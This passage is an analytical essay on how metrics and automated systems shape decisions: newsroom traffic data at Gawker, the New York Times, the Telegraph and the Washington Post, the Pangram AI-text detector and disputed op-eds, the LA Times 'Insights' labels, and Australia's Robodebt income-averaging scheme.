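Yet many of Gawker's writers said they had more freedom there than at traditional publications, and some left and came back. They could choose their subjects and write in their own voice as long as their posts kept drawing traffic. Several found abusive comments more stressful than the rankings, and a few used high traffic to reassure themselves that they were good at their jobs. People who hated the system had probably left or never applied, so these interviews may understate the harm it did.

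At The New York Times, editors could generally see the figures and reporters could not. Editors worried that reporters would chase popular subjects or misread the data. One editor was annoyed by reporters who wanted a story on the home page because readers were emailing it to each other. But editors shared figures when it suited them. One said of the data, "If I need to prove a point, I go there." When a reporter was unhappy about covering a World Series baseball game for a blog instead of the printed paper, another editor asked an analyst for traffic data to show him that the blog would have more readers.

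Some reporters got around the restriction by looking over the shoulders of colleagues who had access. The Times also had an older score, a count in annual reviews of how many of a reporter's stories had made the front page. One former reporter said this count mattered more than anything else, even though she worked only online. Because it reflected editors' own choices, reporters could not use it to challenge them.

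### Why the same figures had different effects

The Times and Gawker both used Chartbeat, so the software alone cannot explain the difference. Petre points to their histories. Gawker had long defined itself against the established press and strongly emphasized numbers. The Times had a prestigious name and a controlling family that had long shielded the newsroom from commercial pressure. Access to the numbers also mattered. Gawker's writers could see one another's numbers and competed over them, while Times editors could choose which numbers to show.

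Angèle Christin, who studies communication at Stanford, compared a news site in New York with one in Paris. In LSE's *Web analytics in the workplace*, she describes shadowing and repeatedly interviewing web journalists and editors in the two cities over several years. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) draws on four years of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews.

According to the summary in *Living in the Market*, editors at the New York site based important decisions on the metrics, but staff writers were relatively unconcerned by them. At the Paris site, editors had mixed feelings about the metrics, while writers fixated on them. How much writers worry about metrics may therefore not reflect how much their editors rely on them.

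Christin begins the book with the history of the press in each country. The Sydney Review of Books places the book in a long line of research showing that French and American journalism play different roles in civil society. History may well explain part of the contrast, but two websites can differ in many other ways, and comparing one site per country cannot separate the effect of history from those other differences. Christin (2014) drew the more modest, practical conclusion that no single strategy for handling metrics suits every publication.

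Neither study shows how much the figures changed what readers got. Petre relied mostly on what staff told her, and called for more research that analyses the articles themselves.

### Pay at The Daily Telegraph

On 11 March 2021 Chris Evans, editor of The Daily Telegraph in London, emailed his staff about linking pay to a score called Stars, according to Newslaundry's *UK’s Daily Telegraph to link journalist salaries to article popularity* (2021). Evans thought it fair for the journalists who won and kept the most subscribers to earn the most, but he wrote that the paper was not ready to do this yet.

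Someone leaked the email to The Guardian. Its report, reprinted by Marketing Magazine, described staff as "alarmed and dismayed" and afraid that the plan would "seriously warp our editorial priorities". Staff thought the plan would favour writers who cover show business, coronavirus and big political stories. They also pointed out that editors often assign stories, so a reporter could lose money because of an editor's decision.

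Evans replied that Stars was not about clicks. *Telegraph’s proposed pay incentives for reporters are about ‘subscriber satisfaction’ not ‘clickbait’* (Ponsford and Tobitt, 2021) explains that the score combined about a dozen measures, including how many readers subscribed and how many stayed. The deputy editor, Mike Adamson, said it rewarded original journalism. Tinworth (2021), in *Rewarding good subscriber content is not the same as rewarding clickbait*, also thought critics had confused two different incentives. The water story supports this defence, because a misleading headline can bring in thousands of page views but is a poor way to keep a subscriber for a year.

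The objection about assignments is harder to answer. If Stars affects pay, an editor who sends one reporter to a royal funeral and another to a planning inquiry has given the first a better chance of a raise, perhaps without meaning to. The newspaper could compare reporters only with others who cover similar subjects, but someone would then have to decide which subjects are similar. Combining a dozen measures also makes the score hard to dispute, because a reporter would need to know how much each one counts.

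Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, worried instead that the plan would produce mediocre clickbait and leave less room for stories that readers did not know they wanted. A score based on past subscriptions does favour subjects that have already sold, although Adamson said Stars encouraged journalists to surprise readers.

Adamson called the proposal "a question at this stage", and managers had not decided whether it would affect salaries or only bonuses. It is unclear whether the Telegraph went ahead. Other publishers had already tied pay to traffic. Forbes paid some freelancers by the number of views, with a different rate for returning readers. Slant, a site that launched in 2015 and closed the next year, paid contributors $5 for every 500 clicks.

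### The Washington Post's cuts of February 2026

On 4 February 2026 The Washington Post announced that it was laying off a large part of its newsroom. *How Jeff Bezos upended The Washington Post with layoffs and cuts* (Mullin, Wemple and Robertson) put the number laid off at roughly 350 of 800 journalists, while Michigan Public (2026) reported that about 500 people would remain. The Post closed its sports and books sections and cut its foreign and metro desks heavily, according to TheWrap's *New Washington Post CEO Vows to ‘Fight Like Hell’ for the Paper*.

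Three days later Will Lewis, the chief executive, stepped down. In a press announcement the Post sent out that Saturday night, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the paper's owner, made his first public comment since the layoffs. He said that readers provide a "roadmap to success" every day, then added, "The data tells us what is valuable and where to focus." Press Gazette, Axios' *Washington Post names acting CEO as Will Lewis exits* (2026) and Fortune (2026) all give the same wording for the sentence about data.

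Bezos was introducing the new leadership and looking ahead, so his sentence is weaker evidence of why the Post made the cuts than it may appear when quoted next to them. But other managers did connect the cuts to the use of data. According to Montevideo Portal's *Jeff Bezos se pronunció por primera vez tras recortes masivos*, the executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff on the day of the layoffs that the company had a long way to go in using data to inform what it wrote and how it published. Jeff D'Onofrio, who replaced Lewis, said that "customer data will drive our decisions", Mediaweek reports.

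The overall size of the cuts came from a savings target rather than audience data, though the data may have helped managers choose which desks to cut. Mullin and colleagues report that the Post was losing more than $100 million a year, and that Bezos told Murray in late November that he wanted to halve the newsroom's budget and double the productivity of the remaining staff, while protecting areas such as investigative journalism. Murray told staff that there was "a major cost-savings target that we had to hit".

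The Post's measures also depend heavily on their designers' choices. D'Onofrio told staff that the cost of each "story-unit" had doubled since 2020, Columbia Journalism Review reports. The cost per story would double if spending rose by a fifth and the number of stories fell by two-fifths, whether the paper had become wasteful or had moved reporters from short items to long investigations. The same article describes a planned "audience value score" from 0 to 100, based on reading time, shares and similar figures, so someone has to decide how much a share counts relative to a minute of reading.

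Decisions made above the newsroom can also lower audience figures. Axios writes that Lewis's conflicts with staff and Bezos's orders for the opinion section helped drive talented people away, which added to the paper's business problems. If a columnist leaves and her readers follow her, the column's traffic falls, but the traffic figures don't record why she left.

Bezos has not always followed the data either. In 2024 he wrote an essay about trust and credibility defending the Post's decision not to endorse a presidential candidate. Semafor argued that the paper could either publish the endorsement its analytics favoured or wilfully ignore the data, as Bezos had done in the essay. He may have been right to ignore it, and Semafor found some of his reasoning sound. But if an owner can set audience data aside when he thinks a principle is at stake, following the data is also his choice.

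### Did the audience decide?

Studies from before the internet, cited by Petre, found that print journalists took little interest in audience surveys or letters. They pictured a typical reader, often a member of their own family, and trusted their colleagues' opinions over the public's. At the Times, some reporters still treated the paper's circulation as the readership of their own stories. Traffic data corrects that mistake and can also reveal an audience that editors had underestimated, such as readers willing to pay for local politics coverage.

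The financial argument is also serious, because a bankrupt newspaper cannot report the news. In 2019 Columbia Journalism Review described how popular items at the Post brought in readers who might then see serious reporting. The newsroom had grown to nearly 900 people, and the paper was in its fourth straight profitable year. After the 2026 cuts, the Post said that it "must listen to data from our audience in order to be relevant".

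But the study of the city newspaper suggests limits to what better data can do. Martin and colleagues found that even the sections that brought in the most digital subscription revenue did not bring in enough to cover their own salaries. They estimate that the paper would need a subsidy of about $11,000 a year for each additional investigative article to break even on it. A publisher who keeps only the sections that cover their costs through digital subscriptions might have to close all of them. Keeping any would take money from advertisers, print subscribers, donors or an owner, and someone would have to decide which sections deserve it.

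Readers of the Post clicked, shared and canceled subscriptions, but nobody asked them whether the paper should close its sports section. A reader may skip reports on the county budget for months and still want someone watching the county. Petre warns against equating what people click on with what they truly want. Anyone who says the audience decided is attributing the decision to millions of people who cannot explain or change it.

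Bezos and his managers could do both. The Post's union recognised this when it demanded that he rescind the layoffs or sell the paper, as Fortune reports. The annual losses are less than a tenth of one percent of his $234 billion fortune, so he could have kept covering them. He is entitled to want a newspaper that supports itself, and many owners would have cut sooner. But a dismissed sports reporter who is told that the data showed where to focus has little she can dispute. If her editor instead tells her what the section cost, how many subscribers it brought in, and that the owner did not think it was worth the shortfall, she can check the figures and tell him what they left out.

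## Newsrooms: software that judges authorship and viewpoint

In 2026 readers began to question publicly whether a person or a machine had written an article, often posting a screenshot from an AI detector called Pangram. Universities usually keep the results private when they run detectors on their students' work, but anyone can run Pangram on a newspaper article and post the result, so a writer may face an accusation before any editor has looked into it. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times had begun using software for a different purpose, to label the politics of its opinion pieces.

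### How Pangram became the usual test

Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram, which makes software that detects AI-written text, in 2023. By August 2026 it had a deal with the newsletter platform Substack that lets readers scan posts for machine writing, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later. People also use it on fiction. It flagged almost all of the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing as machine-written, according to The Week's *Pangram*, but the author says the story is entirely his own work.

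Many older detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. Pangram, like Turnitin's detector, is a trained classifier. It is a neural network trained on human and machine writing, and its maker compares its task to identifying an author by the many small choices in a sentence. Pangram puts unusual weight on avoiding false positives, and says it tuned version 3.1 to be five times less likely to wrongly flag a human text than to miss a machine-written one. Alberto, in *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop*, likens this to the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

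As with Turnitin, the percentage is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, though many people read it as the chance that AI wrote the article. Spero has called the detector a black box because it cannot provide detailed reasons for flagging a text.

### What a reading is worth

Pangram says that version 4 of its AI detector, released in July 2026, wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human texts, or about one in 24,000. Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, points out that this figure is for long English texts in complete sentences. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives almost the same rate for academic essays and contrasts it with about one in 200 for Turnitin.

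Outside tests also found very few errors, but were too small to confirm a rate that low. In 2026 the research institute Epoch AI ran three detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of them, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A detector that wrongly flagged one text in 200 would still have about an 8 percent chance of making no mistakes on that test.

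A University of Chicago study used 1,992 human-written passages, some from news articles, to test AI text detectors, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that only Pangram stayed within strict error limits for all four AI models tested. The researchers suggest that each institution set its own cap on false positives, such as 0.5 percent, before comparing tools.

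The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which classified them all as human-written. The Guild still warned publishers never to decide on a detector's result alone. It argued that language models learned from professional prose, so a skilled writer's work may resemble their output.

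Epoch AI's result is also less relevant to some of the newspaper disputes than it seems, because Epoch counted a text as flagged only if Pangram labeled it "AI", not "Mixed". Pangram uses the "AI" label only when it attributes more than 80 percent of a text to AI. Two of the best-known newspaper readings were 79 percent and "over 70 percent", which apparently fall into the mixed range. In the study of admissions essays, counting mixed verdicts as flags helped to raise GPTZero's false positives about tenfold.

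All of these tests use old texts, but the accused articles date from 2026, when many writers read chatbot prose every day. Alex Kirshner wrote in Slate that he worries he has started to absorb a chatbot's way of thinking. He runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences so that it would not flag them. If other writers have picked up such habits without noticing, Pangram may wrongly flag new writing more often than old, and tests on old texts cannot measure the difference.

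Pangram's defenders have a good answer to the charge, made in an essay in the Pan African Review, that detectors mistake African writers' formal English for a machine's. The blogger Cremieux ran the journal's archived articles through Pangram, which flagged none from before language models and a growing share afterwards. If formal English alone set off the detector, it should have flagged some of the older articles too. The check covered only articles that the Internet Archive had saved.

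The critics' best evidence is that Pangram can rate the same text differently depending on how much of it is entered at once. An accuser told the essayist Freddie deBoer that Pangram rated a section of his work, about 300 words long, 100 percent AI. deBoer says he wrote it himself, and in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* he reports that he got the same result for the section. But when he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram rated all of it human. It also rated the flagged section human when he broke it into smaller pieces.

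Pangram's result can depend on how much of an article someone pastes in. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 passages of 300 words. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of passages that short, an accuser who tried all 16 would have roughly a 15 percent chance of finding at least one false flag to post. An editor who receives a screenshot of a flagged passage should at least put the whole article through Pangram.

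### A disclaimer and a defence in August 2026

In August 2026, readers asked whether AI had written a Financial Times column on American tariffs by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann. The AI detector Pangram attributed 79 percent of it to AI, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The FT put a note above the column saying that AI had helped condense a longer draft before submission, and that the paper's editorial code prohibits AI in the writing process.

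The note does not mention a detector. Readers had raised questions before it appeared, and the Pangram reading may have added to them, but the FT could not have learned from any reading that a longer draft existed. It presumably learned that from Hausmann or his files. The editors then decided that he had broken a rule and that the column should stay up. They did not say in the note whether the shortening changed his argument or his figures.

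Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended an article written with AI, in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's attempts to lower long-term bond yields. Some sentences sounded like a chatbot's, such as "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." When Jeff Stein, a reporter for the news site NOTUS, phoned to ask about this, Druckenmiller replied that he writes everything with AI for the same reason that he uses a calculator for maths (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

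Pangram gave the article 100 percent, but Druckenmiller's admission settled whether he had used AI. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected some of its suggestions, which makes the score harder to interpret. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, notes that people credit the detector with unmasking AI use at the Journal. A reporter's phone call deserves at least as much of the credit.

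Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, said the question was whether an article reflects its author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). The Journal had published no AI rules for outside contributors, so Druckenmiller had not broken any. In a later column, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Can Write the Manual. Should It Write the Column?* (2026), Gigot argued that the AI use did not need to be disclosed and that pretending contributors never use such tools would be dishonest.

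Other editors disagreed. The journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept an op-ed written by AI. Matthew Fleischer of the San Francisco Chronicle said, "Our audience is paying for the words and thoughts of human beings."

Gigot's position has a precedent in ghostwriting. Aides have long written op-eds for presidents and chief executives without disclosure, and Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, thinks readers roughly understand this. But in a passage quoted in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026), he says editors are responsible for knowing who or what did the writing. It is unclear whether the Journal's editors knew before Stein called.

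Gigot's test is easy to apply to a man the Journal has dealt with for many years. If a stranger submits a persuasive essay, an editor has much less evidence of whether the argument is the writer's own. Still, Gigot gave his reasons publicly, so readers could dispute them.

### Jonathan Alpert's essay

In March 2026, readers accused Kate Gilgan of using AI for an essay in Modern Love, the New York Times column of personal stories. Al Jazeera's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتسلل إلى صفحات الرأي بالصحف الأمريكية الكبرى* reported that one detector attributed more than 60 percent of the essay to AI, while others gave lower figures or found no clear AI use. Gilgan said she had not copied text from chatbots but had used three of them as editing assistants. In May, the Times barred contributors from using generative AI to draft, edit, rephrase or even "clean up" their writing.

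On 25 November 2026 the Times published an essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers soon posted screenshots in which Pangram attributed over 70 percent of the text to AI. For *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, Dupré (2026) ran the essay through Pangram and got the same result. The matching result confirms that the screenshots were genuine but is not independent evidence about who wrote the essay.

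Dupré also made a more informative comparison, between several articles that Alpert published elsewhere in 2026 and his articles from the 2010s. Pangram attributed over 90 percent of the text in the recent articles to AI, and rated the older ones, including one in the Times in 2012, as entirely human. Alpert therefore did not always write in a style that Pangram mistakes for AI. One editor's habits are also unlikely to explain the recent results, because those articles appeared in several publications.

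The comparison does not rule out an honest change of style. Alpert said that his writing had evolved, that many editors had helped shape it, and that the Times essay had gone through several rounds of revision. If Pangram mistakes his current style for AI writing, it may do so in every recent article. The evidence is enough for an editor to ask serious questions, but it does not prove that he used AI.

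Alpert denied using AI for the Times essay or the other articles. He suspected that some of the criticism was politically motivated and asked whether writers must now document their work in case someone accuses them. The accused students at Australian Catholic University faced the same difficulty, but Alpert had the advantage of having worked on the text with editors.

Those editors could compare the draft he submitted with the published version, ask for earlier drafts and talk to him about how he wrote it. They could also interpret the rule. Alpert told Dupré that he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions from his email or word-processing software. Some of that software now contains generative AI, and only the Times can decide whether accepting such a suggestion counts as using AI to "clean up" a text.

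The Times did not respond to Dupré's request for comment, and no later statement has surfaced. It may have investigated privately and believed the essayist's denial. Readers had only that denial and the software's percentage, with no finding from the Times, which was best placed to make one. On 3 December, Townhall's *NYTimes' Had a Brutal Guest Essay About Family Members* (2026) was still quoting the essay at length and discussing its politics.

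### What an accurate reading leaves open

Even if Pangram were right about every article, editors would still have to decide what AI use means for publication, and they disagree. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI, the FT added a note, and the Journal defended its contributor. The writers may have used AI to different degrees, but the papers also had different rules and different views of what they owed readers.

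The Washington Post has a rule against AI use in guest essays but did not say publicly whether one writer had broken it. Pangram, an AI detector, rated an August 2026 essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, 100 percent AI. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Schnell said the thinking was his own but that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". On its face, Schnell's account describes a breach, regardless of Pangram's rating. A Post spokesperson cited the policy but did not comment on the 17 guest articles that Pangram had flagged in whole or in part.

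Schnell also noted that he is not a native English speaker and that there is evidence of bias against such writers. That could be a reason to distrust the reading, but it has no bearing on the use he acknowledged. The Post pointed to the promise it asks of writers but did not say what it does when a writer appears to have broken it.

Albergotti ran 310 guest articles from the Post, the Times and the Journal through Pangram, which labelled ten as AI and another 40 as partly AI. Even if Pangram wrongly labels one human text in 200 as AI, a much higher rate than the company claims, we would expect only one or two of the ten to be mistakes. This is good evidence that some guest writers use AI. But an editor who removed all ten articles might wrong one or two honest writers, and would still have to decide about the other 40.

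Identifying who or what wrote an article does not establish whether it is true. Westenberg, in *In 5 years, nobody will give a damn about AI-detectors*, argues that knowing how someone produced a text does not settle whether it is good or whether its author can be trusted. That goes a little too far, because machine writing does seem to contain more errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found AI-generated articles 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. Pangram's founders co-wrote the paper, which used Pangram to identify the AI-generated articles. If the finding holds, an AI flag is a good reason to check an article's facts.

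But someone still has to check an essay's claims. Alpert's essay cites a study in which 37 percent of Americans surveyed reported a "political breakup", and 40 percent of those said one involved a relative. An editor can look up both figures. Nobody has alleged that Alpert invented his stories about unnamed patients, but they are harder to verify, whether he or a chatbot wrote the sentences.

Text that a detector clears may still be inaccurate or written by AI. In Epoch's test, Pangram missed 10 percent of passages in which a language model had imitated a particular author's style. Editors who relied on detectors alone would be most likely to catch the contributors who did the least to hide their use of AI.

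New York Focus, a local news site, used an AI detector's results as a reason to question officials. It ran 54 op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged AI text in 28, and then contacted the politicians. Nine acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, in ten articles altogether. Four denied it, nine did not reply, and five could not be sure, although the articles carried their names. Readers could learn about that uncertainty only because a reporter asked.

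### The Los Angeles Times's "Insights"

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began attaching machine-generated notes to opinion pieces and other articles written from a personal viewpoint. The feature, called Insights, placed each article on a political scale from left to right, summarised its points and listed opposing views. A notice told readers that the editorial staff did not create or edit the notes. Pangram's users can look for drafts and admissions to check who wrote a text, but no comparable fact can confirm a label such as "center left", because it depends on where someone puts the centre.

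Patrick Soon-Shiong, the paper's owner, argued that more varied viewpoints would serve its journalistic mission and help readers navigate national issues, which is a reasonable aim for an opinion section. The staff union supported helping readers tell news from opinion, but its vice chair, Matt Hamilton, doubted that AI analysis that no editor had vetted would increase trust. He also said the money could have gone to the paper's journalists, who had received no cost-of-living raise since 2021.

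Insights ran into trouble within about a day, over a column by Gustavo Arellano on the centenary of Anaheim's removal of Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. Among the opposing views, Insights listed a note that some local accounts treated the 1920s Klan as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change, and so played down its hatred. Many readers took this as a defence of the Klan. Arellano said the note was accurate, because people in Orange County had long minimised what the Klan was.

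Both reactions make sense. The note described how some people had excused the Klan, which was part of the history Arellano was writing about. But because it appeared in a list of counterarguments, it looked like a reply to him. An editor who read it before publication could have moved it or made clear whose view it was. Instead, the paper removed the notes from his column after readers complained, and kept the feature on other articles.

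## Robodebt: welfare debts raised by averaging

Australians who complained about Robodebt, a government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, waited years for a result, unlike the Los Angeles Times's readers. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government used the scheme to claim A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

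Robodebt relied on dividing a year's income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Unlike with the secret calculations behind Houston's teacher scores, anyone with a few payslips could see how this might go wrong, so secret or complicated software can't explain why nobody stopped the scheme for more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, looked for the explanation among officials, lawyers and ministers. It heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

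### From a tax record to a debt

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits under the name Centrelink and recovered overpayments. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of welfare policy.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office separately holds a figure for each person's wages over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation, describes how DHS turned that yearly figure into a debt:

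1. DHS obtained the recipient's employment income for a whole tax year.
2. Its software divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. The software compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, DHS wrote to the person and invited them to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings.
5. If the person did not prove this, DHS treated the average as their real earnings and demanded repayment of the benefit they would have lost at that income.

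In the last step, the system automatically raised a debt based on the average, so someone who never saw the letter ended up with the same debt as someone who had cheated.

### How averaging created false debts

Suppose a waiter works for half the year and earns A$26,000. She then loses her job, spends the other half on benefits, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights of work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
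|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to DHS | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000 in earnings. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would have cut her benefit by A$450, so DHS demands 13 times that, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

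A cleaner earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year. For 13 of those fortnights she also draws the full benefit and reports no earnings, so she does owe A$5,850. The tax office has the same annual figure, A$26,000, for both women, so a calculation based on that figure alone cannot distinguish them, but their payslips would.

Let *Y* be a person's income for the year, *yᵢ* their actual earnings in fortnight *i*, and *r*(*y*) the amount by which earnings of *y* reduce the benefit. The correct reduction over *n* fortnights on benefit is the sum of the *r*(*yᵢ*), while averaging gives *n* × *r*(*Y*/26). The two are certain to agree only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight. If the person reported their earnings accurately and averaging gives a larger reduction, the whole difference is a false debt.

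Uneven earnings are common among people who need benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, uses students as an example in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in *The Conversation*. Their academic year does not match the tax year, which ends in June. A student on benefits who finishes a degree in November and starts a job in December will earn a full wage for the rest of the tax year. Averaging spreads that wage back over the months when she was studying.

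Whiteford warned about this in 2017. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

### The checks that DHS removed

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for decades before Robodebt and had sometimes used averages. But a compliance officer first investigated the case by asking employers for details and talking to the recipient, and used an average only if there was still too little information to work out the fortnightly earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this practice had apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints, if any.

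The work was slow. In 2014 the department had staff to review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year, but tax records for 2013–14 alone showed mismatches for 260,000 people. Some of those people had probably been overpaid, and DHS had good reason to look for a faster way to find them. The new proposal covered about 867,000 cases over three years, which would have taken officers 29 years at the old rate.

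Robodebt saved labour by leaving out the inquiries to employers and the officer's assessment of the evidence. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, for debts going back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. A former waiter, for example, may no longer have payslips from a café that closed in 2012.

DHS knew early on that many people would not supply any evidence. In an initial pilot, staff applied the new method by hand, and a draft briefing from July 2015 recorded that 60 percent of people had not responded. The department used the tax data to raise debts against them. If the same share failed to respond across all 867,000 cases, DHS would treat average earnings as real earnings for about 520,000 people without hearing from them. Some might have been hiding income, but others might have moved house or not understood the letter.

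An earlier internal test should also have worried officials. In November 2014 a project officer applied averaging to cases from 2010–11, and 94 percent came out as overpayments. Averaging produces a debt for almost anyone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefit for the rest, so honest people could have accounted for much of the 94 percent. A manager who trusted the method could instead read the figure as proof that nearly everyone with a mismatch owed money.

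DHS's lawyers questioned the accuracy of the debts in July 2014. They suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, one of the managers developing the scheme, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". According to another member of staff, the consensus in later discussions with the lawyers was that people could correct wrong debts through internal review and appeal. This meant that the first proper check would come only after the department had demanded the money, and only if the person knew enough to ask for a review.

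Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, believed they were not changing anything in principle, because DHS had always used averages "as a last resort". Both inquiries accepted that they were sincere. But officers had previously used averages after contacting employers and the recipient, whereas under Robodebt the department used them after sending a letter and getting no satisfactory answer.

### How the legal warning disappeared

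Australian law requires the department to assess income in the fortnight in which a person earns or receives it. In 2014 DSS lawyers advised that calculating benefits from averages might therefore be inconsistent with the law. Staff in DHS's compliance branch already thought that a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it.

On 12 February 2015 DHS sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that DHS recognised in the briefing that averaging would need a change in the law. Eight days later Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the proposal further.

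DSS then held firm for a few days. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, told Malisa Golightly, who held the same rank at DHS, that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, who worked for Golightly, met two DSS managers and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He also had references to averaging removed from the document and added a statement that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that these changes were cosmetic and that Withnell knew it.

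His claim was hard to reconcile with the budget. DHS had calculated savings of A$1.2 billion by assuming that software would average the income of everyone who did not respond. Without averaging, DHS would have needed far more compliance officers, and nobody had proposed hiring them. A reader could see this by comparing the number of cases with the number of staff.

The commission concluded that the two DSS managers must have known by 25 March that the scheme still involved averaging, and that they had come to accept DHS's argument about the last resort. It also thought the Department of Finance must have understood where the savings would come from. Withnell's deception is therefore only part of the explanation, since officials who understood the method also let it through.

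A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, and ministers worked mostly from summaries written by the Department of Finance. They treated the department heads' signatures as a guarantee that someone had dealt with any legal problem. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes Holmes, who found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal.

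### The Ombudsman's investigation

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting wrong debts and questioning whether averaging was lawful. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative, and DHS paused the scheme to make improvements.

Wilson now had doubts about using averaging as a last resort, and asked for new legal advice. It arrived on 24 January and reassured her. The Royal Commission later found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

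On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had on averaging. At 11 a.m. on 23 February a DSS official circulated a draft reply that mentioned both the 2014 warning and the new advice. The reply that DSS sent at 4:21 that afternoon mentioned only the new advice. None of the officials who might have removed the 2014 warning could remember what had happened, but Wilson eventually conceded that she had probably removed it.

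The Ombudsman's office asked again the next day, this time for the advice about changing the law. DSS sent both pieces of advice but said the 2014 one had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false and that DSS had held back the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed it. Wilson, whose department Withnell had misled in 2015, was defending the scheme to the Ombudsman in 2017.

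In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law, and DHS resumed the scheme. He had depended on the departments for an honest account, but by then his office also had the 2014 warning and could have asked an independent lawyer which advice was right.

The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman, and a log of his office's communications with the department under investigation. The government reported in February 2026 that it had carried out the recommendations on the Ombudsman.

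### Advice left in draft

Other warnings never became official. In 2017 DHS hired the consulting firm PwC to help fix the scheme's problems. PwC had largely finished its report when work on it stopped. The department paid the rest of the fee but never received the report.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS in a draft that the averaging was not lawful, and the department never had the draft finalised. Leaving unwelcome advice in draft lets officials say that the question is still open. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments either finalise a draft within three months or record why they decided not to.

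Appeals did not stop the averaging either. Some recipients won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and DHS did not appeal against them, though an appeal might have led to a published decision. A successful recipient could escape a debt while the department kept using the same method on other recipients. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such rulings when they raise important legal points, and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

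Renée Leon, who became head of DHS in late 2017, asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, several times in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had overstated the arguments in the scheme's favour. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law, which was much the same problem the 2014 advice had raised before the first letter went out.

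### The courts, the compensation and the harm

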